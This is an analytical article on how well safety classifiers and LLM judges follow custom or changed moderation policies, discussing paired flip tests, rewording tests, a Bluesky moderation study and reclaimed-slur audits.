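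Training on L5, a more realistic case, raised the L5 score from 70.3% to 84.4%, while the L1 score fell from 47.5% to 40.7% and the L2 score from 20.6% to 19.2%. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* calls these drops severe, but with only about 120 images, both could be chance. The L3 and L4 scores rose slightly. Training on L4 caused a larger drop, lowering the L5 score by 12 points.

SafeGuard-VL was supposed to adapt better because its training varied the policies. When trained on only the original images, it scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B under all five policies. When edited images were added, it scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B under three policies and lower under two. On PolicyShiftBench, Song and colleagues found that the version trained without edited images had a pair score of 4.0%, compared with 4.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

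The same version's F1 on UnsafeBench, an image benchmark with one fixed policy, rose from 41.7% to 62.4%. The training seems to have made SafeGuard-VL better at recognizing harmful images without making it more responsive to the written policy. A better score on a fixed-policy benchmark could therefore mislead an operator who wants to change the rules.

One of the published examples shows an antique revolver in a museum-like display. L2 allows historical and educational pictures of weapons. QwenGuard, a classifier trained on LlavaGuard's data, flagged the picture, while SafeGuard-VL correctly passed it. But part of SafeGuard-VL's explanation was that the picture showed no "sabotage" or "inefficient distraction", and L2 has no rule about either, so at least some of its reasons did not come from the policy.

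SafeEditBench is also an outside check on PolicyShiftGuard, since a different group chose the benchmark's policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7% overall, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from. The 13-point gain is worthwhile, but the same training raised F1 on PolicyShiftBench by 56 points. Much of the improvement evidently depends on the test policies resembling the ones in training.

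### No equivalent test for text

No published text benchmark seems to test classifiers on each item under opposing written policies and give credit only when both verdicts are right, although several come close.

FlexBench, from *FlexGuard* (2026), gives the same text different correct labels under strict, moderate and loose enforcement, so its labels could supply flip pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that FlexBench varies how strictly a fixed taxonomy applies and does not supply a new written policy. A classifier could do well on it by raising or lowering its threshold, but that wouldn't help a forum that wants to permit cannabis and still prohibit cocaine.

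SafePyramid, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first contains separate rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third restates the rules in fictional terms. Some exceptions waive a rule, so the same conversation breaks the rule under the first policy but not the second. But the benchmark scores models on finding the exact set of violated rules under each policy separately, and does not measure whether a model judges such a rule correctly under both. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, found the exact set in 54.0% of cases with separate rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with fictional terms.

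*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a benchmark of 59,997 pairs, each matching one policy with one record of an AI agent's actions, rather than one record judged under two policies. It measures accuracy and F1.

Li and colleagues' deletion probe of DynaGuard is closer to the paired design, but it only relaxes policies, so it can't show whether a classifier starts flagging content when a policy becomes stricter. gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, so neither image test applies to it.

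## Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

The paired tests above check whether a classifier changes its verdict when the policy changes, but a classifier could pass them without following the policy. Suppose one judges every post on the cannabis forum correctly under the original policy, then reverses its verdict whenever anyone edits the policy's text. It would score 100% on a test made up entirely of flip pairs. It would also start flagging picnic announcements if the staff replaced "may not" with "must not", and only a rewording test would catch that error.

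A classifier that ignores the policy will pass any rewording test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge (a general language model that grades other models' output) that largely ignored its instructions. In a test on 1,000 health conversations, another model rewrote the grading criterion to mean the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict as required for only 16.8% of one chatbot's answers and 32.2% of another's. Because its verdicts changed so rarely, this judge would probably look very reliable in a rewording test.

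### Five rewrites of one policy

Weng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the models they used to judge AI agents, in a study published in May 2026 and later revised. They took records of agents' actions from two public datasets, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 records, Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each. The researchers chose these models because companies tend to use cheap ones for automated checks.

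The base policy listed six kinds of unsafe behavior, such as assisting with illegal activity and sharing user data without authorization. Another model wrote five rewrites of the policy for each record. Three were meant to keep the policy's meaning. One of these changed the sentence structure, one replaced words with synonyms, and one moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that these rewrites preserved the policy on the six points described earlier.

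The other two rewrites changed the meaning slightly. One softened "must not" to "should avoid". The other described safe behavior before unsafe behavior, which can change the default verdict when the evidence is incomplete.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Under the strict policy, an agent may share user data only if the user has explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, sharing is unsafe only if the user clearly didn't authorize the recipient or the disclosure causes significant harm.

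### What changed the verdicts

The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. The figures for equivalent rewrites are excess flips, so a negative figure means a rewrite changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did.

| Judge | Strict to lenient | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
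| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Switching to the lenient policy changed 398 verdicts across the four judges, 397 of them from "unsafe" to "safe", so the policy clearly affects how these judges classify content.

Equivalent rewrites had a much smaller effect, but the combined effect was too large to be chance for every judge except GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers had set 5 percentage points as the threshold for practical importance before the test, and only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded it across all equivalent rewrites.

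Moving the exceptions did the most harm for three of the four judges. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1% as the largest effect of any equivalent rewrite, although their results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when the policy's sentence structure was changed. The DeepSeek result is more reliable. In data the researchers collected later, it was 9.5%, while the Gemini figure fell to 2.1%, possibly because Google had updated the model.

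Their example of a moved exception also changes more than the exception's position. The original clause prohibits sharing private information without verified authorization. The rewrite first says that sharing is acceptable with authorization, then calls unauthorized sharing a violation, so a judge may give the opening permission too much weight. The researchers accept that the new order could make one obligation stand out more, but argue that a judge should still apply the whole policy. This seems right, since an operator who tidies up a policy by moving its exceptions to the top doesn't expect to change the rules.

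In one case, an agent found copyrighted health information on a public website and republished it in a blog post. Human labelers had called this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "safe" three times under the base policy and once under the version with a new sentence structure. It answered "unsafe" when the policy used synonyms and when the exceptions came first. Its explanation for the exceptions-first verdict was that the agent had shared private or confidential information without authorization, although the information was already public.

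The example is less clear-cut than the labels suggest. Republishing copyrighted material might count as illegal activity, which the base policy prohibits. DeepSeek also judged the record only once under each rewrite, so its verdicts may partly reflect chance.

The judges mostly failed on different records rather than on a shared set of difficult ones. For any two judges, fewer than 20% of the records that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both.

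### Can the judges tell the difference?

In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for every judge, even after subtracting random variation. This doesn't fit their conclusion, as stated, that judges respond to changes in meaning and wording with comparable strength and "cannot tell the two apart". The two effects are close only for Gemini 3 Flash, and only with the 26.6% figure that counts its malformed answers as changed verdicts.

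But switching from strict to lenient changes all six rules and the default at once, so the two slight changes in meaning are a fairer comparison. All figures below are excess flips.

| Judge | All equivalent rewrites | "Must not" softened | Safe behavior first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | −2.5% | 3.0% |
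| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% |

The claim looks more plausible here, since small changes in meaning moved about as many verdicts as changes in wording alone. But that may be the right response, because softening a verb should change the verdict on few records, and the annotators judged that 30% of these rewrites hadn't changed the meaning at all. There is also some sign that the judges responded to meaning, since putting safe behavior first moved three judges' verdicts toward "safe" more often than chance would explain.

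Counting changed verdicts can't settle the question, because the researchers didn't establish the correct verdict for each record under each rewrite. If a rewrite slightly changed the policy's meaning, we can't tell whether a changed verdict was correct or an error.

The strict-to-lenient result has a similar weakness. On clear records, where the human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agreed, a judge's verdict arguably shouldn't change either. But 30% to 68% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The lenient policy may have been more permissive than the lenient standard the labelers used, or the new default may explain many of the changes, as discussed earlier. A judge that followed only the instruction to lean toward "safe" would also change its verdicts in the expected direction every time.

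### Flips on clear cases and the Policy Invariance Score

The study also found that 18% to 43% of flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they happened on clear records under equivalent rewrites. These are percentages of all flips under the five rewrites, not of all verdicts, and they include random variation.

DeepSeek's reported 43% share of unreasonable flips is less alarming when compared with the 40% expected if its flips had been spread evenly over all records and rewrites. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and two thirds of the ASSEBench records it judged were clear, which gives 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%. The same calculation gives 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reported share was 31%, and 30% for GPT-5.4-mini, whose reported share was 18%. These shares mainly show whether a judge's flips were concentrated on records where some instability is understandable, which DeepSeek's were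 not.

Verdict changes are easier to interpret on clear records, where the human labels agree. Equivalent rewrites of the policy changed 2.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on these records beyond random variation, 3.3% of Claude Haiku's, 3.7% of DeepSeek's and 6.5% of Gemini's (leaving out malformed answers). All four effects were statistically significant, so rewording can change verdicts even on clear records, though not very often.

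Weng and colleagues combine their measures into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is best:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the expected direction, and U is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.47, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the researchers counted its malformed answers.

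The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, shows a problem with this score. The lenient policy changed 59.0% of its verdicts, all in the expected direction. Equivalent rewrites changed slightly fewer verdicts than identical reruns did (−0.8%). A judge that follows the policy should behave this way, yet the model scored only 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". The entire deduction comes from its unreasonable flips, 31% of the total, which random variation alone could explain.

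More generally, U doesn't depend on how many verdicts changed. A judge that changed one verdict in a thousand would score zero if that change was unreasonable. An operator would learn more from the separate measures.

GPT-5.6 Sol may still be slightly sensitive to wording. The researchers appear to have compared the verdict under each rewritten policy with the majority verdict from three identical runs, but measured random variation by comparing single runs with each other. As explained earlier, this mismatch understates the excess flips. Sol's identical runs disagreed 6.3% of the time, so the method could hide a real effect of about 2 percentage points.

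### A different policy, a different ranking

The researchers repeated the test on 150 records with a second base policy, built around ASSEBench's own risk categories. Switching from its strict to its lenient version changed 45% to 60% of verdicts, all in the expected direction. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning again changed a few verdicts, with excess flips of 0.5% to 6.1%.

But the order of the judges changed. GPT-5.4-mini, the least sensitive to rewording of the original four, was now the most sensitive, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least sensitive, at 0.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 7.6% to 1.9%. So an operator can't rely on a published ranking to choose a model that will be stable under their own policy. Moving the exceptions was still the equivalent rewrite that disrupted DeepSeek most, at 7.2%.

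### Wording in content moderation

Researchers at Spotify (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, *Policy-as-Prompt*, 2025) found similar effects in a policy for user posts. They gave GPT-4o-mini 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists, which moderators had labeled under categories such as hate and self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles with roughly the same content. A version with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version the lowest. Accuracy also varied between plain text and formats such as JSON.

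Two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different verdicts on some requests. An operator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the two were interchangeable. Some of the disagreement may be random variation, though, and the shorter version may have left out something relevant.

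When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, accuracy rose on average, so length in itself wasn't the problem with the wordy version. That version made the policy longer without adding much information.

Some models are far more sensitive to rewording than these results suggest. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) reworded the instructions for four small general models. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to provoke false alarms, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts under the original wording and 49% under the new one, while still flagging 99% of the harmful ones. Random variation can't explain the drop, because the error rates hardly changed between repeated runs. The same rewording barely changed the false-alarm rates of Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 21% to 24%, and Gemma-2-9B, which rose from 34% to 35%.

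Swapping the answer letters had an even larger effect in some cases. The models originally answered A to flag an item and B to pass it, and Hu reversed the two. When OLMo-2-7B judged whether everyday actions were moral or immoral, the swap raised its false alarms from 3% to 73% and cut the share of immoral actions it missed from 80% to 2%. The model apparently tended to answer B in both versions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a related effect in models that grade answers on a numerical scale. Reversing the numbers while keeping their definitions shifted the grades, although the effect differed between models.

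Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that before relying on a model, operators should test how sensitive it is to the wording of its policy. They also worry that communities will start writing rules to suit the model. The Spotify results give some reason for that concern, since an operator could raise accuracy by choosing the layout that worked best for GPT-4o-mini. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats sensitivity to wording as a reason to judge content by comparing it with past cases instead.

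### What carries over to dedicated classifiers

None of these studies reworded the policy for a dedicated classifier such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard. The closest evidence is that DynaGuard's accuracy dropped when Li and colleagues reordered its rules without rewording them.

The percentages for general models are a poor guide to how safety classifiers behave, because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior greatly. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B from Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose false alarms halved in Hu's rewording test. On the six benchmarks Hu used for both models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 82% of harmless items and Llama Guard 3 about 5%, each with its own prompt format. A classifier trained on a few fixed definitions might make more errors when the phrasing is unfamiliar, or it might ignore the definitions and give the same verdicts however they are phrased.

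The method carries over, and parts of it are easier to apply. An operator who runs Llama Guard or ShieldGemma on their own computers can expect little random variation, so almost every changed verdict after a rewrite would come from the wording. These models also give a probability for "unsafe" or "Yes", which can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict. With gpt-oss-safeguard, operators should repeat each run because its reasoning can vary. They also choose its output labels, so they should try different ones.

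The cannabis forum's staff could write two equivalent versions of each policy, prohibiting and permitting, and run the classifier on every test post under all four texts. A classifier that follows the policy would flag a licensed shop's offer under both prohibiting texts and pass it under both permitting ones. One that ignores the policy would give the same verdict all four times, and one that responds to wording would give different verdicts under two texts with the same meaning.

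## Testing classifiers on a real platform's rules

Researchers wrote most of the policies discussed so far for their own experiments. The social network Bluesky has a policy that moderators apply every day. Its posts and the labels that its moderation service attaches to them are public, so outsiders can test a classifier on them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this with two safety classifiers and twelve general models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

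### Four sets of posts

They collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025 and chose four sets of 1,000, many of them with images:

- random posts, spread evenly over the ten months;
- moderated posts, which carried one of nine Bluesky labels, in equal numbers;
- near-moderated posts, which carried no label but closely resembled the moderated ones in meaning;
- safe posts, from verified accounts of organizations such as news outlets and universities.

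Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. They counted a post as a violation if it needed a label. Bluesky allows a lot of this content, including consensual adult material, once it has a label. The researchers found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the moderated ones, 35% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones.

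The models received a policy of about 3,000 words, made up of short label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules. They had Anthropic's Claude turn the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses, into policy points. The reconstruction seems to have been useful, because adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that general models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to the human ones.

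### What the Bluesky policy changed

Llama Guard 4 classified the posts twice, first with Meta's 14 categories and then with Bluesky's definitions and detailed rules. The table compares it with Llama 4 Scout, a general Meta model. It also compares Shieldstral, a newer classifier, with a general Mistral model. The first three numeric columns cover the random posts. The counts are calculated from the published rates, which fit 988 posts with 24 violations, so a few posts seem to be missing.

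| Model and policy | Violations missed (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) | F1 | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's categories | 14 | 104 | 14% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 12 | 62 | 24% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 4 | 46 | 44% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 1 | 315 | 13% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky policy | 3 | 75 | 35% | 1.6% |

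The best general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 60%. Bluesky's own service reached 22%, because it had labeled only three of the 24 violations.

Llama Guard scored 24% with the Bluesky policy in its prompt, while Llama 4 Scout scored 44%. Majumdar and colleagues overstate this gap in their summary by using Llama Guard's score of 14%, which comes from applying Meta's categories and scoring the verdicts against Bluesky's labels.

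The new policy clearly affected Llama Guard, whose false alarms on safe posts fell by more than two thirds. Some of Meta's categories cover things that respectable organizations often post. For example, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Replacing such categories may explain much of the drop, although the researchers don't report which categories had caused the false alarms.

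The policy did much less for missed violations, as the other two sets show more reliably because they contain hundreds of violations.

| Model and policy | Moderated posts: missed | Moderated posts: F1 | Near-moderated posts: missed | Near-moderated posts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's categories | 47% | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 39% | 73% | 48% | 58% |
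| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 4% | 92% | 7% | 76% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 3% | 91% | 4% | 67% |
| Mistral, Bluesky policy | 4% | 91% | 5% | 75% |

Flagging every moderated post would give an F1 score of about 91%, so the high scores on those posts are not impressive. Llama 4 Scout flagged roughly 70% of the moderated posts that the researchers considered harmless, while Llama Guard flagged about a quarter. But Llama Guard also missed about half of the near-moderated violations.

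Many of the posts the classifier missed were targeted insults, graphic images, or non-explicit nudity. The Bluesky policy defines all three, and none has a close equivalent among Meta's categories, which cover hate and erotica but not plain rudeness. An insult full of profanity isn't hard to recognize, so the classifier's training seems to predispose it to allow content its original taxonomy didn't cover, the same kind of error as allowing roast pork under a policy that prohibits it.

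Llama Guard flagged more of the safe posts than Llama 4 Scout did, but fewer of the near-moderated ones. A different threshold alone couldn't explain both differences, because changing it would move both rates in the same direction. A generally weaker model might make both kinds of error, though.

Another possible cause is the category numbering. In the Bluesky policy, S7 is graphic media and S8 is rude content, but in Meta's training categories S7 is privacy and S8 is intellectual property. If the researchers kept the Bluesky codes when they ran Llama Guard, the model may have mixed the new definitions with the old meanings. They could check this by renumbering the labels and rerunning the same posts.

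### A classifier built for changing policies

The test should have been easier for Shieldstral, since its developers designed it to accept new policies. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. The developers trained it on about 54 million examples, many of which pair one text with two questions, one about the harm it contains and one about a similar harm it doesn't.

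Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' test of unfamiliar categories, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On random Bluesky posts, Shieldstral caught 23 of the 24 violations but also flagged a third of the harmless posts.

These results can both be right, because the harmless posts on Bluesky are a different kind of negative example. In the developers' test, a text that didn't match the question was still harmful in some other way. For instance, a description of a kidnapping was the negative example for a question about physical violence. That test measures whether Shieldstral can tell one harm from another, but not how often it flags harmless text.

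How Majumdar and colleagues ran the classifier may also have added false alarms. They asked ten questions about each post, one for each label and one for other unsafe content, and counted the post as flagged if any answer scored above 0.5. If each question raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the ten together would flag about 34% of them, close to the observed 33%. They also put the whole policy in a field that had held only a brief instruction about the task and how strict to be during training.

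### Comparing a classifier with its base model

The Bluesky study presents Llama 4 Scout and Mistral as the base models of the two classifiers. Both general models had a higher F1 on random posts than their classifiers, by 20 points for Llama and 22 for Mistral, but neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a version of Llama 4 Scout that had not yet been trained to follow instructions in chat, while Majumdar and colleagues tested the version that had. Each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers has one shared sub-network, which processes every input, and sixteen others, which a router chooses among. Meta removed the sixteen and the router, then fine-tuned the rest as a classifier without further general training. Llama Guard's lower score could therefore come from the lost sub-networks, the missing instruction training, the safety training, or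 a combination.

Llama Guard and Scout may also have received different policy texts. The study says that Llama Guard received the complete Bluesky policy, but the study's appendix mentions only the label definitions and detailed rules. Scout may have received the community guidelines as well.

The other pair is even less alike. Calvi and colleagues built Shieldstral on Ministral-3B. The "Mistral" model in the Bluesky study appears to be Mistral Small 3.2, which is eight times as large, with 24 billion parameters.

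Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral's actual base model before and after training and got the opposite result. Before safety training, Ministral-3B flagged nothing. Training on public datasets raised its F1 to 61.1%, and adding the generated contrasting examples raised it to 84.4%. This is a large benefit, but the test favored the trained model because the same language models generated the validation set and part of the training data. A program that flagged everything would have scored about 77%. The untuned model may also have flagged nothing because it couldn't handle the question format, as happened with Llama 2 in Meta's first Llama Guard test.

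The Bluesky results are good evidence that a community would have done better with the general models available, but much weaker evidence that safety training destroyed an ability to follow policies.

### Slurs used by the people they target

Some communities permit language that most safety training treats as hateful. Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or affection. Their audit covers 300 texts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men) and the b-word. At least five people from the relevant community judged each text. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the texts as reclaimed use and the rest as derogatory.

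Nearly half of the content came from Twitter. Another 141 texts came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote largely to fool hate speech classifiers, so not all of the content came from real conversations.

The three dedicated classifiers that could run on an operator's own computers treated slurs differently on paper.

| Classifier | Relevant policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Prohibits attacks on protected groups and names racial slurs, but permits positive references to a group | F1 of 45%, rising to 64% after the researchers added a permission for reclaimed language |
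| Llama Guard 3 | Prohibits content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race or sex | Flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate |
| WildGuard | Accepts no written policy | Flagged every reclaimed use |

F1 works differently here because the researchers treated reclaimed use as the category to find, so WildGuard scored zero even though it caught nearly all of the derogatory posts. A program that never flagged anything would score 74%, higher than ShieldGemma scored even with the added permission.

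### Is it the wording or the word?

ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a group. A friendly post with the n-word may contain both, so the guidance conflicts and a careful human reader could flag the post. The wording is a less obvious explanation for errors on the b-word and f-word, which aren't racial slurs. Under its original policy, ShieldGemma's scores varied less between the three slurs than other moderation systems' scores did. This suggests that the mention of racial slurs wasn't the main cause of the errors, though the policy's general ban on attacking protected groups could have affected the scores for all three.

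Llama Guard's definition doesn't mention slurs, and using one affectionately doesn't demean anyone, so its false alarms look more like the result of a learned association between the word and hate than of the written policy. WildGuard received no policy, so its false alarms can't come from one. However, it was judging free-standing posts as if they were requests to a chatbot, which its developers didn't train it to do.

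A third explanation, which the design can't rule out for any of these classifiers, is that they flagged posts because they couldn't tell who wrote them. Chance and Chang's annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the classifiers received the text without that information. The same sentence can be a greeting or an insult depending on who says it, so a classifier might know about reclaimed language, understand the policy, and still flag the post.

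The added permission for reclaimed slurs is a partial test of whether ShieldGemma follows the written policy. Across all three slurs, it lowered the classifier's average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the classifier became more lenient overall and no better at telling the two apart. This seems right for the n-word, where the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). But for the three slurs together, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the classifier might have distinguished them to some extent.

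The smaller change for derogatory posts might also be an effect of the probability scale. Suppose the new sentence lowered every post's log-odds by 0.55. A post that started at a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.46, a drop of 0.14, while one that started at 0.95 would fall only to 0.92. If derogatory posts started closer to 1, the same shift would lower their probabilities less. Comparing changes in log-odds would remove this effect, but those changes can't be calculated from the published averages.

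Operators can rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard 3's prompt, as Majumdar and colleagues did with Llama Guard 4, although Chance and Chang say that Llama Guard 3 can't be steered through its prompt. The audit ran Llama Guard 3 only with its standard categories, so it doesn't show how the model would classify reclaimed slurs if the hate category explicitly permitted them.

The audit's base-model comparisons use models closer in size than the Bluesky comparisons do, and they show no consistent harm from safety training. ShieldGemma scored higher than Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.01 higher than Llama 3.1. However, the researchers asked the general models to sort slurs into reclaimed and derogatory uses, while the classifiers judged whether the text was hateful or unsafe, so a difference in scores could come from the question as easily as from the training.

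### What realistic tests gain and lose

Violations are much rarer among the random Bluesky posts than in a balanced set of flip pairs. Because they were so rare, 70% of Llama 4 Scout's flags were false alarms, even though it caught 20 of the 24 violations and flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless posts. An operator who had tested it only on equal numbers of good and bad posts would expect far fewer of its flags to be wrong.

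Real rules also contain tensions that an experimenter would probably remove. One Bluesky user wrote that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Google's Gemma 4 labeled this a threat, citing the policy's rule against promoting violence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, citing the same policy's protection for vigorous political debate. Two researchers who reviewed disagreements between these models often couldn't agree on which had made the better decision (Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

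The correct verdicts are not fully certain. In the random set, the two annotators at first disagreed about 31 posts, more than the number of violations they eventually found. None of the annotators were professional moderators. Bluesky's decisions wouldn't have been a more reliable standard, because the researchers judged that about one in six of the posts it had labeled were harmless. The platform may have made mistakes, or it may have known about the surrounding conversation, which the researchers left out.

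Neither study has true flip pairs. Llama Guard classified the same Bluesky posts under two policies, but nobody determined the correct verdicts under Meta's categories. If someone did, many of the insults would become flip pairs, because Bluesky's policy covers rudeness and Meta's doesn't. A pair score could then be computed from Llama Guard's existing verdicts.

### A community with its own norms

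Which classifier suits a community depends on what it does with flagged posts. Suppose a network gets 10,000 posts a day that resemble Bluesky's random set, about 240 of them violations. Shieldstral would flag around 3,400 posts and miss about 10 violations. Llama Guard, given the community's policy, would flag about 750 posts and miss roughly 120 violations. Shieldstral could help choose which posts human moderators read first, but it is far too inaccurate to remove posts automatically, since more than 3,000 of its flags would be wrong. Llama Guard would give moderators a shorter queue, but the queue would leave out half the violations.

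Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and sending the rest to people. They also want platforms to audit a system before using it and to report results separately for each community. Separate reporting seems sensible, because a small group's posts have little effect on an overall score. In their audit, almost every system's agreement with the annotators was near or below chance for the n-word.

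Neumann and colleagues worry that if a model makes moderation decisions, volunteer moderators may lose the expertise they need to notice its bad decisions. Volunteers learn their community's norms partly by applying them to difficult posts, and they use that knowledge to revise the rules. Some moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that people can't get around it, which would leave members unable to see the exact rules that govern their posts. Neumann and colleagues think that models should only assist human decisions and members should be able to appeal.

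A community can sometimes supply the information a classifier lacks. The cannabis forum's staff, for example, could check licenses when shops register and add "verified retailer" to each shop's posts before the classifier sees them. Doing the same for reclaimed slurs would require a record of members' race or sexuality, which many communities would rightly refuse to keep. They would do better to let a moderator who knows the people involved decide.

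## Finding out why a verdict does not move

Suppose the cannabis forum's staff replace their ban with a rule that allows licensed shops, and the classifier keeps flagging a licensed shop's offer. A paired test can measure how often this happens, but several faults could cause it, and they need different repairs. The staff can often narrow down the cause with a few dozen posts if they start by checking the classifier's scores and then change one thing at a time.

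### Scores before verdicts

The score matters because a policy change can move it without changing the verdict. In a simplified model, the content and the policy each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of "violation", which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a probability p. Real classifiers don't combine their inputs this neatly. If the shop's offer contributes +3 and the permission contributes −2, the probability is 0.95 before the staff add the permission and 0.73 afterwards. Both are above a threshold of 0.5, so the verdict stays the same.

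This classifier used the permission, but the content outweighed it. If the score had stayed at 0.95, the permission would have had no effect on the verdict.

The table applies the same permission to three posts.

| Content's contribution | Probability before | Probability after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | No violation |
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | Violation |
| +6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | Violation |

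A classifier that keeps half of its flags after an edit may therefore be using the policy for every post but changing its verdict only on the milder ones. In the bottom row, the same shift in log-odds lowers the probability by less than 0.02, so the staff should compare log-odds rather than probabilities.

In a Meta employee's Llama Guard 2 example about a bank's competitors, prohibiting any mention of competitors raised the probability of "unsafe" from 0.020 to 0.148. The verdict stayed "safe" because this raised the log-odds by only about 2.1, and changing the verdict required an increase of 3.9.

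A change in score alone doesn't show that the classifier understood the edit. The licensed shop's score should fall more than it does after an irrelevant edit of the same length. It should also fall more than the score of a post offering cocaine, because otherwise the classifier may just have become more lenient about drugs.

This comparison is easy with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. But after reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard may assign nearly all the probability to one verdict. Its operators can instead run it on each post many times and count the "violation" verdicts. If 70% of 50 runs return "violation", the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

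If a score is identical to many decimal places before and after the edit, the staff should check whether the new text reached the model, because almost any change to the input moves a language model's probabilities slightly. *AdaGuard* reports tests of a decision model called Laya, whose input limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) cut off text in all 1,000 test cases. Laya judged 54.4% of them correctly, where guessing would get about half.

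### Causes and checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier missed a fact in the content | State the fact plainly in the post | The verdict changes |
| The policy is too long or complex | Keep only the edited rule and the default | The verdict changes |
| Fine-tuning weakened instruction following | Run the classifier's base model on the same pairs | The base model gets them right |
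| The base model's own safety training | Run the base model on pairs about drugs and about harmless subjects | It fails mainly on drugs |
| The training data gave such content only one label | Make the same kind of edit on a subject no taxonomy covers | The classifier follows that edit but not the one about drugs |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. More than one cause can apply, and some results fit two causes. For example, a classifier that fails only on the topic of drugs may have learned this failure in fine-tuning or inherited it from its base model.

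### Missed facts and difficult policies

A classifier can follow the policy and still return an unchanged score. If it doesn't detect that the seller is licensed, it may reasonably treat the post as outside the permission. The staff can test this by adding a sentence to the post: "The seller is a licensed retailer, the cannabis has passed testing, and buyers must be 21 or over." They should also run the longer post under the original ban, where it is still a violation. If the classifier passes it there too, the added sentence may have changed the score only by making the post sound respectable.

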